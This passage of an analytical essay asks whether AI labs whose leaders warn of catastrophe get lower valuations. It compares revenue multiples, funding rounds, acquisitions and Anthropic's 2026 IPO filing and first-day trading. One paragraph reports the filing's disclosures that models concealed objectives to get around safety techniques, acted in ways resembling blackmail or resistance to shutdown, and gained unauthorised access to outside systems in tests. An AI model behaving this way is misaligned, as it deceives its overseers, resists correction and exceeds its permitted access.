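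Strong demand in May is some evidence against a large discount, though it is weaker than it sounds. Several investors told TechCrunch that the round was greatly oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic was selling (*Ahead of its IPO, Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei shrugs off doubts*, 2026). So the warnings had not left Anthropic short of buyers at $965 billion. But excess demand also suggests that Anthropic could have charged more. It apparently chose not to, perhaps because it wanted particular shareholders or a comfortable margin below the price of its coming listing. Part of any gap between the May price and the highest possible price would then result from that choice.

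A discount might show up more clearly in the terms of the deals than in the valuations. Nervous investors can agree to a high price but protect themselves by insisting on preferred shares, or on extra shares if a later round is priced lower. Two laboratories could then announce the same valuation even though one had given investors much better terms to get it. The announcements of Anthropic's rounds do not include such terms.

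## Do companies with reassuring leaders fetch higher prices?

A steady discount on Anthropic would not show in its own price history, but it should show in a comparison with laboratories whose leaders are more reassuring. Few such laboratories exist. By late 2026 the heads of the largest American laboratories had all warned of catastrophe, and the best-known reassuring leaders, Huang and Zuckerberg, ran companies that make most of their money from chips and advertising, respectively.

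### Laboratories with revenue

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Multiplied by four, that is $40 billion a year for OpenAI and about $68 billion for Anthropic. In early November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. About two weeks later, Anthropic listed at an offer price that implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

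The French laboratory Mistral is the only company in this group with a reassuring leader. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the New York Times in April 2024 that talk of human-level AI was about creating God, and that he did not believe in it. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Mensch had said in January that he expected more than €1 billion in revenue for the year.

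| Company | Leader's message | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Warning (Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down, September 2026) | $1.25 trillion, November 2026 | $40 billion (third quarter × 4) | 31.3 |
| Anthropic | Warning (Amodei, September 2026) | about $1.5 trillion, November 2026 | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | 22.1 |
| Mistral | Reassuring (Mensch, April 2024) | over €21 billion, September 2026 | over €1 billion (forecast for 2026) | about 21 |
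| xAI | Warning (Musk, 2024) | about $250 billion, February 2026 | mixed with the social network X | – |

xAI has no usable multiple because it had absorbed X before SpaceX bought it, so its revenue includes X's advertising.

Mistral's multiple is no higher than Anthropic's, although small companies usually have higher multiples than large ones. If Mistral's sales rose during the year, its multiple would be even lower when calculated from run-rate revenue. This is some evidence that investors don't pay a large premium for reassuring leaders, but it comes from one company, and Mensch made his statement more than two years before the valuation. Mistral also offers European governments and businesses an alternative to American suppliers, which they may value regardless of Mensch's views on catastrophe.

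OpenAI's multiple is 42% higher than Anthropic's. Both leaders warn, but Altman's message is milder, so the gap could reflect an optimism premium. It could also reflect accounting, because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, as The Straits Times notes. The gap would disappear if OpenAI's method cut Anthropic's revenue by 29%. OpenAI was also growing quickly during the quarter. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts its net annualised revenue at $50 billion by the end of September, which would make its multiple only 25. Anthropic's multiple is uncertain too. The lower of the two share counts behind its first-day valuations would reduce it to about 16.

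The companies also had to raise very different amounts. OpenAI had raised $11 billion by 6 November, less than 1% of its valuation. By Miller's reasoning, it could sell only to its most enthusiastic investors, while Anthropic's much larger listing could not rely on such investors alone. Even some of Anthropic's existing investors thought $1.5 trillion unrealistic, and Deutscher reports that one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion.

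OpenAI's investors may have paid too much for growth. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Investors who paid on 6 November could not have known the month's final figures.

### The same two companies on earlier dates

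Altman's message changed a good deal between 2025 and 2026, and both companies set new prices at roughly the same times, so tracking the gap between their multiples over that period gives a rough test of whether his tone affected OpenAI's price. Comparing the multiples on a single date could not separate his tone from everything else about OpenAI.

Amodei and Altman differed widely in tone in early 2025. The Future of Life Institute records that Amodei called an AI summit in Paris a "missed opportunity" and warned of threats to millions of lives. Altman's public statements had become notably more optimistic, and in May he told Congress that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

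The first three OpenAI multiples below use run-rates of about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, $13 billion in autumn 2025 and $24 billion in March 2026. The November figures for both companies use third-quarter revenue.

| Date | OpenAI's valuation | OpenAI's multiple | Anthropic's multiple | OpenAI compared with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $300 billion | 54.5 | 61.5 | 11% lower |
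| September–October 2025 | $500 billion | 38.5 | 36.6 | 5% higher |
| February–March 2026 | $852 billion | 35.5 | 27.1 | 31% higher |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 31.3 | 22.1 | 42% higher |

In March 2025, when Altman sounded optimistic, investors paid less per dollar of revenue for OpenAI than for the company with the less optimistic leader. OpenAI's relative price rose after he backed a slowdown. If investors paid for reassurance, it should have fallen.

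This doesn't prove that warnings raise valuations, because the companies grew at very different speeds. On these measures, Anthropic's revenue rose 68-fold between the first row and the last, and OpenAI's about sevenfold. Anthropic's multiple therefore had much further to fall, which probably explains most of the trend. The trend could hide a modest premium for Altman's optimism in 2025. A large premium is harder to reconcile with the first row, unless investors then expected Anthropic to grow far faster than OpenAI, as some surely did.

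### Did Altman's tone or OpenAI's price change first?

Altman's record also lets us test whether softer talk raised OpenAI's valuation or the reverse. He called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, shortly before OpenAI started as a nonprofit with no shares to sell. The valuations below come from press reports and OpenAI's announcements.

| Date of valuation | OpenAI's valuation | Altman's recent public message |
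|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | about $29 billion | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| October 2023 | about $86 billion (planned share sale) | Asks the Senate for licensing and signs the extinction statement, both in May |
| October 2024 | $157 billion | Publishes an essay in September that does not mention extinction |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | Mostly optimistic |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | Opposes government approval of models in May and writes about the benefits of superintelligence |
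| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Backs Amodei's call to slow down in September |

OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled during 2023 while Altman was warning loudly about AI's risks. In February, as the Future of Life Institute notes, he wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were "existential". His softer remarks came in November, after investors had begun discussing the $86 billion price. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, explains the increase much better than anything Altman said about extinction.

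The order of events is less clear in 2024. According to Obsolete, the only specific downside Altman named in his September essay was change in the labour market. OpenAI closed the $157 billion round the following month, but it was already negotiating that round when the essay appeared. The timing fits Obsolete's view, that growth softened the founders' language, at least as well as it fits the idea that calm talk attracted the money.

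OpenAI's valuation grew about 2.4-fold a year from October 2023 to October 2025, a period when Altman was mostly optimistic. It grew 2.5-fold over the next 13 months, and by the end of that period Altman had backed a slowdown. Investors had agreed on the $1.25 trillion price before his statement of 30 November, so the price does not reflect that statement.

Expected growth again seems to matter more than tone. Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI had revenue of nearly $4 billion in 2024 and forecast $11.6 billion for 2025. A $300 billion valuation was about 75 times 2024 revenue but only 26 times the 2025 forecast. Investors who believed the forecast had a reason to pay double the previous price.

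### Laboratories with almost nothing to sell

A leader's message should matter most at laboratories with no sales, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. They promised to insulate its safety work from "short-term commercial pressures", according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company*. Sutskever counts as a leader who warns of catastrophe, since he wrote in a July 2023 OpenAI post, which he co-authored, that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

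Three months after SSI's launch, investors including Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz put in $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 the company was valued at $32 billion, though it still had no product or revenue. Sutskever's warnings did not prevent this, but they cannot explain the sixfold rise in seven months either, because his message did not change. Reuters attributed investors' interest to his reputation and to the new research approach he said his team was taking.

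Among researchers about as famous as Sutskever, Yann LeCun is the most outspoken in playing down catastrophe risk. In October 2024, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." He later left Meta to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, not counting the new money.

| Laboratory | Message of founder or leader | Round | Raised | Valuation |
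|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Warning (Sutskever, July 2023) | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| SSI | Warning (as above) | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| Thinking Machines | Unclassified | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Reflection AI | Unclassified | October 2025 | $2 billion | about $8 billion |
| AMI Labs | Reassuring (LeCun, October 2024) | March 2026 | about $1 billion | about $4.5 billion |

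In their first large rounds, Sutskever and LeCun each sold roughly a fifth of a company with no product for about $1 billion. Sutskever had warned of extinction and LeCun had ridiculed the idea, yet investors valued their companies within about 10% of each other. This pair is the AI industry's closest match to the twins in the definition of the optimism premium, and the similar valuations suggest that the premium is small.

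The two companies are not closely matched, however. Prices for AI companies rose enormously between September 2024 and March 2026, so the same price reflected less investor enthusiasm by the time LeCun raised his money. He is also betting that today's language models are a dead end, which many investors doubt for reasons unrelated to safety. And he is AMI's executive chairman, while someone else is chief executive.

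The other two laboratories don't help answer the question. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines with a promise to make AI easier to understand and customise, a message that neither stresses catastrophe nor dismisses it. Reflection AI presents itself as an American rival to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of freely downloadable models. *1789 Said to Join Nvidia in Backing DeepSeek Rival Reflection AI* (Bloomberg Law, September 2025) reported a $1 billion funding round at a valuation of more than $4.5 billion. Both figures had nearly doubled by the time the company announced the round a month later. One backer was 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Such a fund may care more about competition with China than about the founders' views on extinction.

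Nvidia led Reflection's round with $500 million. In July 2026 it also agreed to invest $5 billion in SSI, in a deal that came together within weeks, according to Seetharaman's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (2026). Huang has thus backed a laboratory founded in response to a danger he thinks people exaggerate. SSI said the money would let it expand its computing power tenfold within a year, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicts that much of it will return to Nvidia through chip purchases. The companies did not disclose the valuation, and the $32 billion figure in Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) dates from April 2025, so the deal does not show what Nvidia thought SSI was worth.

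### What acquirers paid

Unlike a minority investor, a company that buys a whole laboratory controls it and can replace a chief executive whose speeches it dislikes. A leader's public message should therefore matter less to an acquirer, unless the leader turns his worries into terms of the sale.

In a 2011 interview, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg named AI as his biggest worry for the century. Google still bought the London laboratory in January 2014, for between $400 million and $650 million according to press reports, although DeepMind sold almost nothing. The founders wanted an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, and Google agreed to create one.

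Facebook had also tried to buy DeepMind. It never published an offer, but some journalists later reported that it would have paid the founders more but would not accept an ethics board. If so, the founders made less because they turned down a higher bid, as Anthropic's founders may have done in 2021, rather than because their fears led a buyer to offer less. Google also gave up little by agreeing to the board, since it never named the members.

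Zuckerberg tried again with SSI, which rejected an offer from Meta in the first half of 2025, according to Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* (2025), which cites CNBC. In a July message to staff and investors, published in SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever said he was "flattered" by the attention of would-be buyers but did not name Meta. The size of the offer is not public, but Meta was willing to spend billions on an AI company. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, in a deal that valued Scale at about $29 billion.

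After failing to buy SSI, Meta hired Daniel Gross, SSI's chief executive and one of its founders. Meta is one of the most reassuring companies in the industry, and SSI is the laboratory most closely identified with safety. Meta's head may have thought that people at SSI exaggerated the risks, but he still wanted them to work for him.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is the largest of these deals and the least informative. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at about $1 trillion. SpaceX paid in its own shares, so xAI's shareholders received about 20% of the combined company. If xAI had been valued at $200 billion, they would have received 16.7%. Musk controlled both companies, so xAI's valuation mainly determined how the new company was divided between two overlapping groups of shareholders. No outside bidder tested the valuation, and neither group had to rely on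 Musk's speeches to learn his views on catastrophe.

### Why so few companies cannot settle it

A researcher with enough data would run a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a price while holding the others fixed. A reasonable version would be

log(value) = a + b × reassuring + c₁ × log(revenue) + c₂ × growth + c₃ × fame + c₄ × computing power + c₅ × date + error

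Here "reassuring" is 1 if the leader reassures and 0 if the leader warns, and "fame" measures how well known the founders are. The number b measures the optimism premium. If b were 0.095, companies with reassuring leaders would be worth about 10% more than otherwise similar companies with leaders who warn, because e^0.095 is about 1.10.

The equation has seven unknown numbers (a, b and the five c's). The tables of companies with and without revenue list eight laboratories, but two have leaders with no clear message. That leaves six companies, and infinitely many combinations of seven numbers would fit six prices perfectly. Three of the six also can't be used. SSI and AMI Labs had no revenue when they raised their money, and zero has no logarithm, while xAI's revenue is mixed up with X's. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral remain, and Mensch is the only reassuring leader among them.

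Adding earlier funding rounds would provide more prices but no more leaders. The prices also aren't independent, since investors look at OpenAI's last round when deciding what to pay for Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have no separate prices.

Even if there were ten comparable companies, five with each kind of leader, and their growth, fame and other measured traits were identical, their values would still differ for unmeasured reasons. If those reasons typically made values differ by a factor of about 1.65 (0.5 on the log scale), companies with reassuring leaders would have to be worth more than twice as much as the others for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A researcher would need more than 860 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% premium.

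If reassurance let a company sell its shares at a higher price and the company spent the extra money on chips, controlling for computing power would hide part of the premium the researcher was looking for. Growth is also hard to measure. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in a year, while Deutscher gives a rise of 77% in its annualised revenue. Companies also sell to different customers, and Axios attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in June to its early focus on businesses.

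One way around these differences might be to check whether the same investor pays more when a laboratory's leader is reassuring, but the result would be hard to interpret. Many large investors do back several laboratories: Amazon has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, Nvidia in OpenAI, SSI and Reflection, and Sequoia, Greenoaks and Alphabet in SSI and Anthropic. But the chip and cloud companies also want customers, and a venture fund that buys into every leading laboratory may just want to be sure of owning the winner, whatever its chief executive says.

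An experiment like the one van Balen and colleagues ran would be better evidence than any regression on these companies. Researchers could give professional investors identical accounts for an AI laboratory and vary only what its chief executive says about catastrophe risk. The difference in their offers for a fixed stake would measure the optimism premium directly, although investors might behave differently when negotiating with a famous founder over billions of real dollars.

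## Do catastrophe warnings in public filings lower a company's price?

Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could endanger humanity, and every buyer could read it. A full experiment would also have offered the same shares to a second group of buyers without the warning. The price that buyers paid is still useful evidence, but it is easy to misread without knowing why companies publish such warnings.

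### Why companies warn their own shareholders

US law requires a company to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy.

Leaving out a risk can be very expensive. The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstated an important fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. They can claim the shares' loss in value, measured from no higher than the offer price. The company pays less if it can show that something else caused the fall.

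Suppose Anthropic had written nothing about its models misbehaving, though a lawyer could have drafted that paragraph in an afternoon. If one of the models then caused a serious accident and the shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion on 980 million shares.

Companies have an extra reason to include thorough warnings the first time they sell shares to the public. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection from suits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements if meaningful warnings accompany them, but it excluded first public offerings. Judges have developed a similar protection, which can still help a company that put specific warnings beside its forecasts. Anthropic made very hopeful forecasts that such warnings could help protect. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports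 that the company told investors AI would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had, and that it could bring cures for major diseases "within reach".

Companies therefore disclose risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, whatever their leaders say in public. The State of AI, a website, gives Anthropic's warnings more weight. It argues that talk of existential risk had done the company little harm, and had even helped sell its products, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. That liability is a good reason to believe that Anthropic did not understate the danger by much, but it does little to rule out overstatement, because shareholders who lose money rarely complain that a warning was too strong.

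### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price when it announced on 26 October that it had filed its prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). The risk factors ran to about 69,800 words (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), which would take an average reader nearly five hours to read. Meta's risk factors ran to 15,600 words when it listed as Facebook in 2012.

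Length is a bad measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ranked second in Mills's comparison with 50,400 words, more than three times as many as Meta, even though few people fear extinction from quantum computers.

In its main warning about catastrophe, a single long sentence, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is milder than what its chief executive, Amodei, says in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that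 Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

If he is right, the people who prepared the listing thought buyers would prefer a calmer message than Amodei's, which fits the view that markets reward reassurance. But lawyers routinely write this way, and they may have had no view on what investors would pay for. Anthropic also did not hide its concerns. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter in which the founders say they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers".

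Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down its research alone, and that most of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development depended on the whole industry taking part. This may have been the most reassuring part of the document for shareholders. An industry-wide halt of one year would cost each company some profit, but a company that halted alone would also lose customers to its rivals.

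Anthropic was more specific about how its models behave. It disclosed that they had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail or resisted shutdown. It said four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also warned that its models now do much of its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

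The law partly explains why Anthropic described past incidents so plainly. A company can get into legal trouble for describing something that has already happened as only a future possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on those grounds over a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which would be hard to challenge in the same way.

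### Risks that could cost shareholders money

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, a commentary by Chakravorti (2026), objects that the company lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as risks to itself. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about the potential harms to everyone else. This criticism has some force as a point about Anthropic's duty to the public, but a buyer needs to know the risks to the company to decide what a share is worth.

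For example, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company has promised to cover other parties' losses without a cap, and that its insurance didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

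Unlike extinction, an accident of this kind could ruin Anthropic and leave its rivals in business. In the earlier formula for share prices, a fast-growing company had a gap of three percentage points between the return investors want and its growth rate. A 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that wipes out its shareholders would lower the price of such a company by about 3%:

1 − 3 ÷ (3 + 0.1) ≈ 3.2%

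For a company valued at $1.5 trillion, that reduction is nearly $50 billion. But it would be due to the product, so a laboratory with the same product and a more reassuring leader should get the same reduction.

The risk factor most relevant to the optimism premium is political. Anthropic warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Nolan lists possible nationalisation, Amodei's reputation and the Pentagon dispute among the other risks. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

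Here the company told buyers that its message might cost them money, in ways that would hurt Anthropic but not Meta. The reassurance view predicts such costs. However, a risk factor names something that could happen without giving its probability, so a buyer could read the passage and lower their price by 5%, or not at all. Buyers had also watched the government take Fable 5 offline in June, so they already knew without reading the filing that it might happen again.

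### Filings and leaders do not match

SpaceX's prospectus shows that a company's risk factors can differ from its leader's opinions. Musk has given a 10–20% chance that AI goes badly, close to Amodei's range. Yet SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, while Anthropic devoted 93 of 335, according to Ortutay. On AI, SpaceX warned investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot, Grok, carried heightened risks such as explicit content, misinformation and damage to its reputation. Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "existential extremes" in a listing. The comparison is imperfect because AI is only part of SpaceX's business, and its rockets carry risks of their own.

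Milder warnings about AI have become common. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. These companies wrote mostly about legal trouble and competition, and many of the passages were too generic for investors to learn much about the company.

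A warning that nearly half of all companies publish can have little effect on one company's share price relative to another's. Warnings about catastrophe are still rare in filings, but they could spread in the same way. Once one AI laboratory has warned investors about human extinction, a rival's lawyers will find it harder to justify leaving that warning out. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Its prospectus will probably contain a similar warning, whatever Altman is saying by then.

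### What research says about risk factors and prices

Economists have studied the wording of filings for years, but not warnings of extinction. Loughran and McDonald (2013), in *IPO First-Day Returns, Offer Price Revisions, Volatility, and Form S-1 Language*, counted words that express uncertainty in American prospectuses. Companies that used more of them had larger price rises on the first day of trading, which means they sold their shares for less than buyers were about to pay. On this evidence, frequent use of words like "may" and "could" is associated with a lower offer price.

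Hanley and Hoberg (2012) reached a more favourable conclusion about disclosure in *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings*. A company can reduce the risk of lawsuits by telling investors more, or by selling its shares cheaply, because buyers who have made money have nothing to sue over. Hanley and Hoberg found that companies use one protection in place of the other, so a company that discloses a lot can charge more for its shares.

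The two findings are compatible if vague language lowers the offer price and specific information raises it. Anthropic's risk factors contain both vague language, in the sentence about existential risk, and specific information, in the account of four models entering other organisations' systems.

Once a company has listed, it repeats its risk factors every year. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclose more of them, and that investors use these disclosures in judging both a company's risk and its share price. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that investors are often slow to react. It compared each company's reports with its own earlier ones between 1995 and 2014. Share prices hardly moved when a company changed its wording, but over the following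 months, shares in the companies that had changed most returned up to 1.88% a month less than shares in those that had changed least. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative about later returns.

None of this measures the effect of Anthropic's warning. Companies in more danger write longer warnings, so a study that links warnings to low prices may be measuring the effect of the danger. The effect in *Lazy Prices* depends on investors failing to notice changes, whereas newspapers around the world reported Anthropic's sentence about humanity within a day. The sentence also contained little news, because anyone who had read Amodei's September essay already knew that his view was more pessimistic.

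The closest thing to a market reaction came from prediction markets, where people bet on future events such as the company's value. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic's value in these markets fell by about 4% around the time of the filing. He attributed the fall to the third-quarter results, which showed revenue growing 45% in three months, slow by Anthropic's standards. If he is right, bettors reacted to slower growth, not to the catastrophe warning. The warning could still account for part of the fall, or good news elsewhere in the filing could have offset its effect.

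### How Anthropic priced its shares

On 10 November Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, kept that range and offered 825 million shares. The next day the company sold 980 million at $83. The price was 12% above the middle of the range and the number of shares was 19% higher than planned, so the offering raised a third more than it would have on the original terms.

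Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion reported by Oreskovic (2026) in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, because existing shareholders sold some of the shares. Seven business partners also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offer price. One of them was Nvidia, a chip supplier to Anthropic, even though Huang has a low opinion of warnings like Amodei's.

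Buyers had 23 days to read the risk factors before Anthropic set the price, and they wanted more shares than it had planned to sell. If the risk factors had badly frightened them, the company would have struggled to reach $70. But the banks chose the price range after the filing, when investors already knew what it contained and what Amodei thought. If buyers were taking 5% off for his warnings, the range already included that discount, and Anthropic could still have priced its shares above the range.

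A comparison with the private round in May is slightly more informative. Between May and the listing, Amodei published his most alarming essay, a researcher resigned with a public warning, and the company told the SEC about existential risk. Anthropic's valuation rose by 55%, from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion, while its revenue rose by about 45%, so its revenue multiple went from 20.5 to 22.1. The November multiple uses a whole quarter's revenue, which understates the latest sales of a growing company, so investors probably paid about as much per dollar of revenue after these warnings as before them.

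That is hard to square with a large new penalty for warning, though not with a steady discount dating from 2021.

### The first day of trading

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, reached $114.99 and slipped to around $95 by the early afternoon, according to CBS News. They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price. A commentator quoted by CBS News blamed "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would be.

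Anthropic's 17% first-day rise was ordinary for a new listing. American companies that have listed since 1980 have gained a little under 20% on average on their first day, according to Jay Ritter, an economist who keeps the standard records. If the warnings had led Anthropic and its banks to set an unusually cautious price, the rise might have been bigger, but first-day returns vary so much that a single result can't rule this out. Anthropic also listed on a day when the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 both fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026).

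By Miller's reasoning, the first-day price mostly reflected the views of optimists, because Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company and doubters could not easily borrow shares that had listed that morning. Anthropic was also the first listed company whose whole business is building frontier AI models, so investors who wanted shares in such a company but disliked Amodei's speeches had no listed alternative. Altman told Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, as Stan reports.

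The analysts who discussed the listing with reporters talked about the technology market rather than catastrophe risk. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research called the listing a critical step in reassuring the market about AI's potential, and Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth Management hoped it would lift technology shares after a bad couple of weeks. Gulf News described investors as worried about a bubble and whether spending on AI would pay off. This fits the view that investors price nearer-term consequences, though analysts seldom mention extinction when explaining a share's movements to reporters.

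### Why reports of the value differ by $450 billion

The two reported closing values, $1.75 trillion and Bhuiyan's $1.3 trillion, correspond to about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares. The higher figure is fully diluted and, according to Gulf News, includes employees' stock options and restricted shares.

| Share price | Value with 18 billion shares | Multiple of yearly revenue | Value with 13.4 billion shares | Multiple of yearly revenue |
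|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer) | $1.50 trillion | 22.1 | $1.11 trillion | 16.3 |
| $111.50 (opening) | $2.01 trillion | 29.6 | $1.49 trillion | 21.9 |
| $97.17 (close) | $1.75 trillion | 25.7 | $1.30 trillion | 19.1 |

The multiples use annualized revenue of $68 billion, which is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, but Anthropic's value at the opening, using the smaller share count, was about the same as its value at the offer price using the larger count.

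The same confusion had appeared before the listing. In the research newsletter *How to Read an AI Headline*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found headlines on 10 November with valuations of the company from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, all based on the same filing and the same range of $70 to $78.

The larger count is better for comparison with the May round. Dividing that round's $965 billion valuation by Forge Global's price of $589.01 a share gives about 1.64 billion shares, or 16.4 billion if each later became ten. That is much closer to 18 billion than to 13.4 billion, particularly as Anthropic has issued new shares since. Someone who compared the May valuation with Bhuiyan's figure would conclude that Anthropic had gained 35% by the end of its first day, but on the larger count it had gained 81%. Mixing the two counts could therefore create or hide the penalty of a few per cent that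 a researcher was looking for.

### The missing $500 billion and the SpaceX comparison

Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation a quarter below the $2 trillion discussed in late October. The prospectus is unlikely to have caused the drop, because Cape Fear Advisors was still using a reported price of $2 trillion on 29 October, three days after the filing. Over the following weeks, AI shares swung sharply and Nvidia lost its chief executive to a scandal. By the day of the listing, American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

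By the newsletter's own calculations, Anthropic's price could also depend heavily on next year's revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* estimates what a buyer at $2 trillion would earn over ten years, assuming that after next year Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer would earn between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. If revenue instead grows at the slowest rate the newsletter measured from the filing, it would reach $193 billion next year, and the buyer would earn between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. Next year's revenue is more than twice as high in the second case, and the price a buyer should be willing to pay would rise roughly in proportion. Investors who disagree that much about sales are unlikely to adjust their price by a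 few per cent because of a chief executive's tone.

SpaceX had listed five months earlier, with less than half as many pages of risk factors and no comparable warning about humanity:

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of risk factors | 38 | 93 |
| Money raised | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
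| Value at the first close | about $2.1 trillion | about $1.75 trillion |
| First-day rise | about 19% | 17% |

Anthropic raised more money, and its shares rose by nearly as much on a day when the market fell. Any harm done by the extra 55 pages was too small to show. The two companies sell different things, though, and both have leaders who warn of catastrophe, so the comparison tests the effect of the filing, not the leader. A prospectus from a laboratory with a reassuring leader would be more useful, particularly if its lawyers included the same sentence about humanity, because that sentence could not then explain any difference in what investors paid.

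## Do share prices fall when AI leaders warn of catastrophe?

Anthropic's listing price reflected years of warnings at once, so it can't show the effect of any single warning. Listed shares allow a more precise test, because a warning reaches investors at a known time and a researcher can compare the price just before with the price just after. Economists use event studies to account for the other reasons share prices move every day.

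### How an event study works

Suppose an AI leader gives an alarming speech before the market opens, and the company's shares fall 4% that day. A researcher first works out how the shares normally behave, usually from several months of daily prices ending before the speech, by fitting the equation

share's return = α + β × market's return + error

α is the share's average gain on a day when the market is flat, and is usually close to zero. β measures how strongly the share follows the market. If β is 1.5, the share tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. The error is the rest of the share's return.

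If the market fell 1% on the day of the speech, the shares would probably have fallen about 1.5% anyway. The abnormal return is the rest of the fall:

abnormal return = −4% − (1.5 × −1%) = −2.5%

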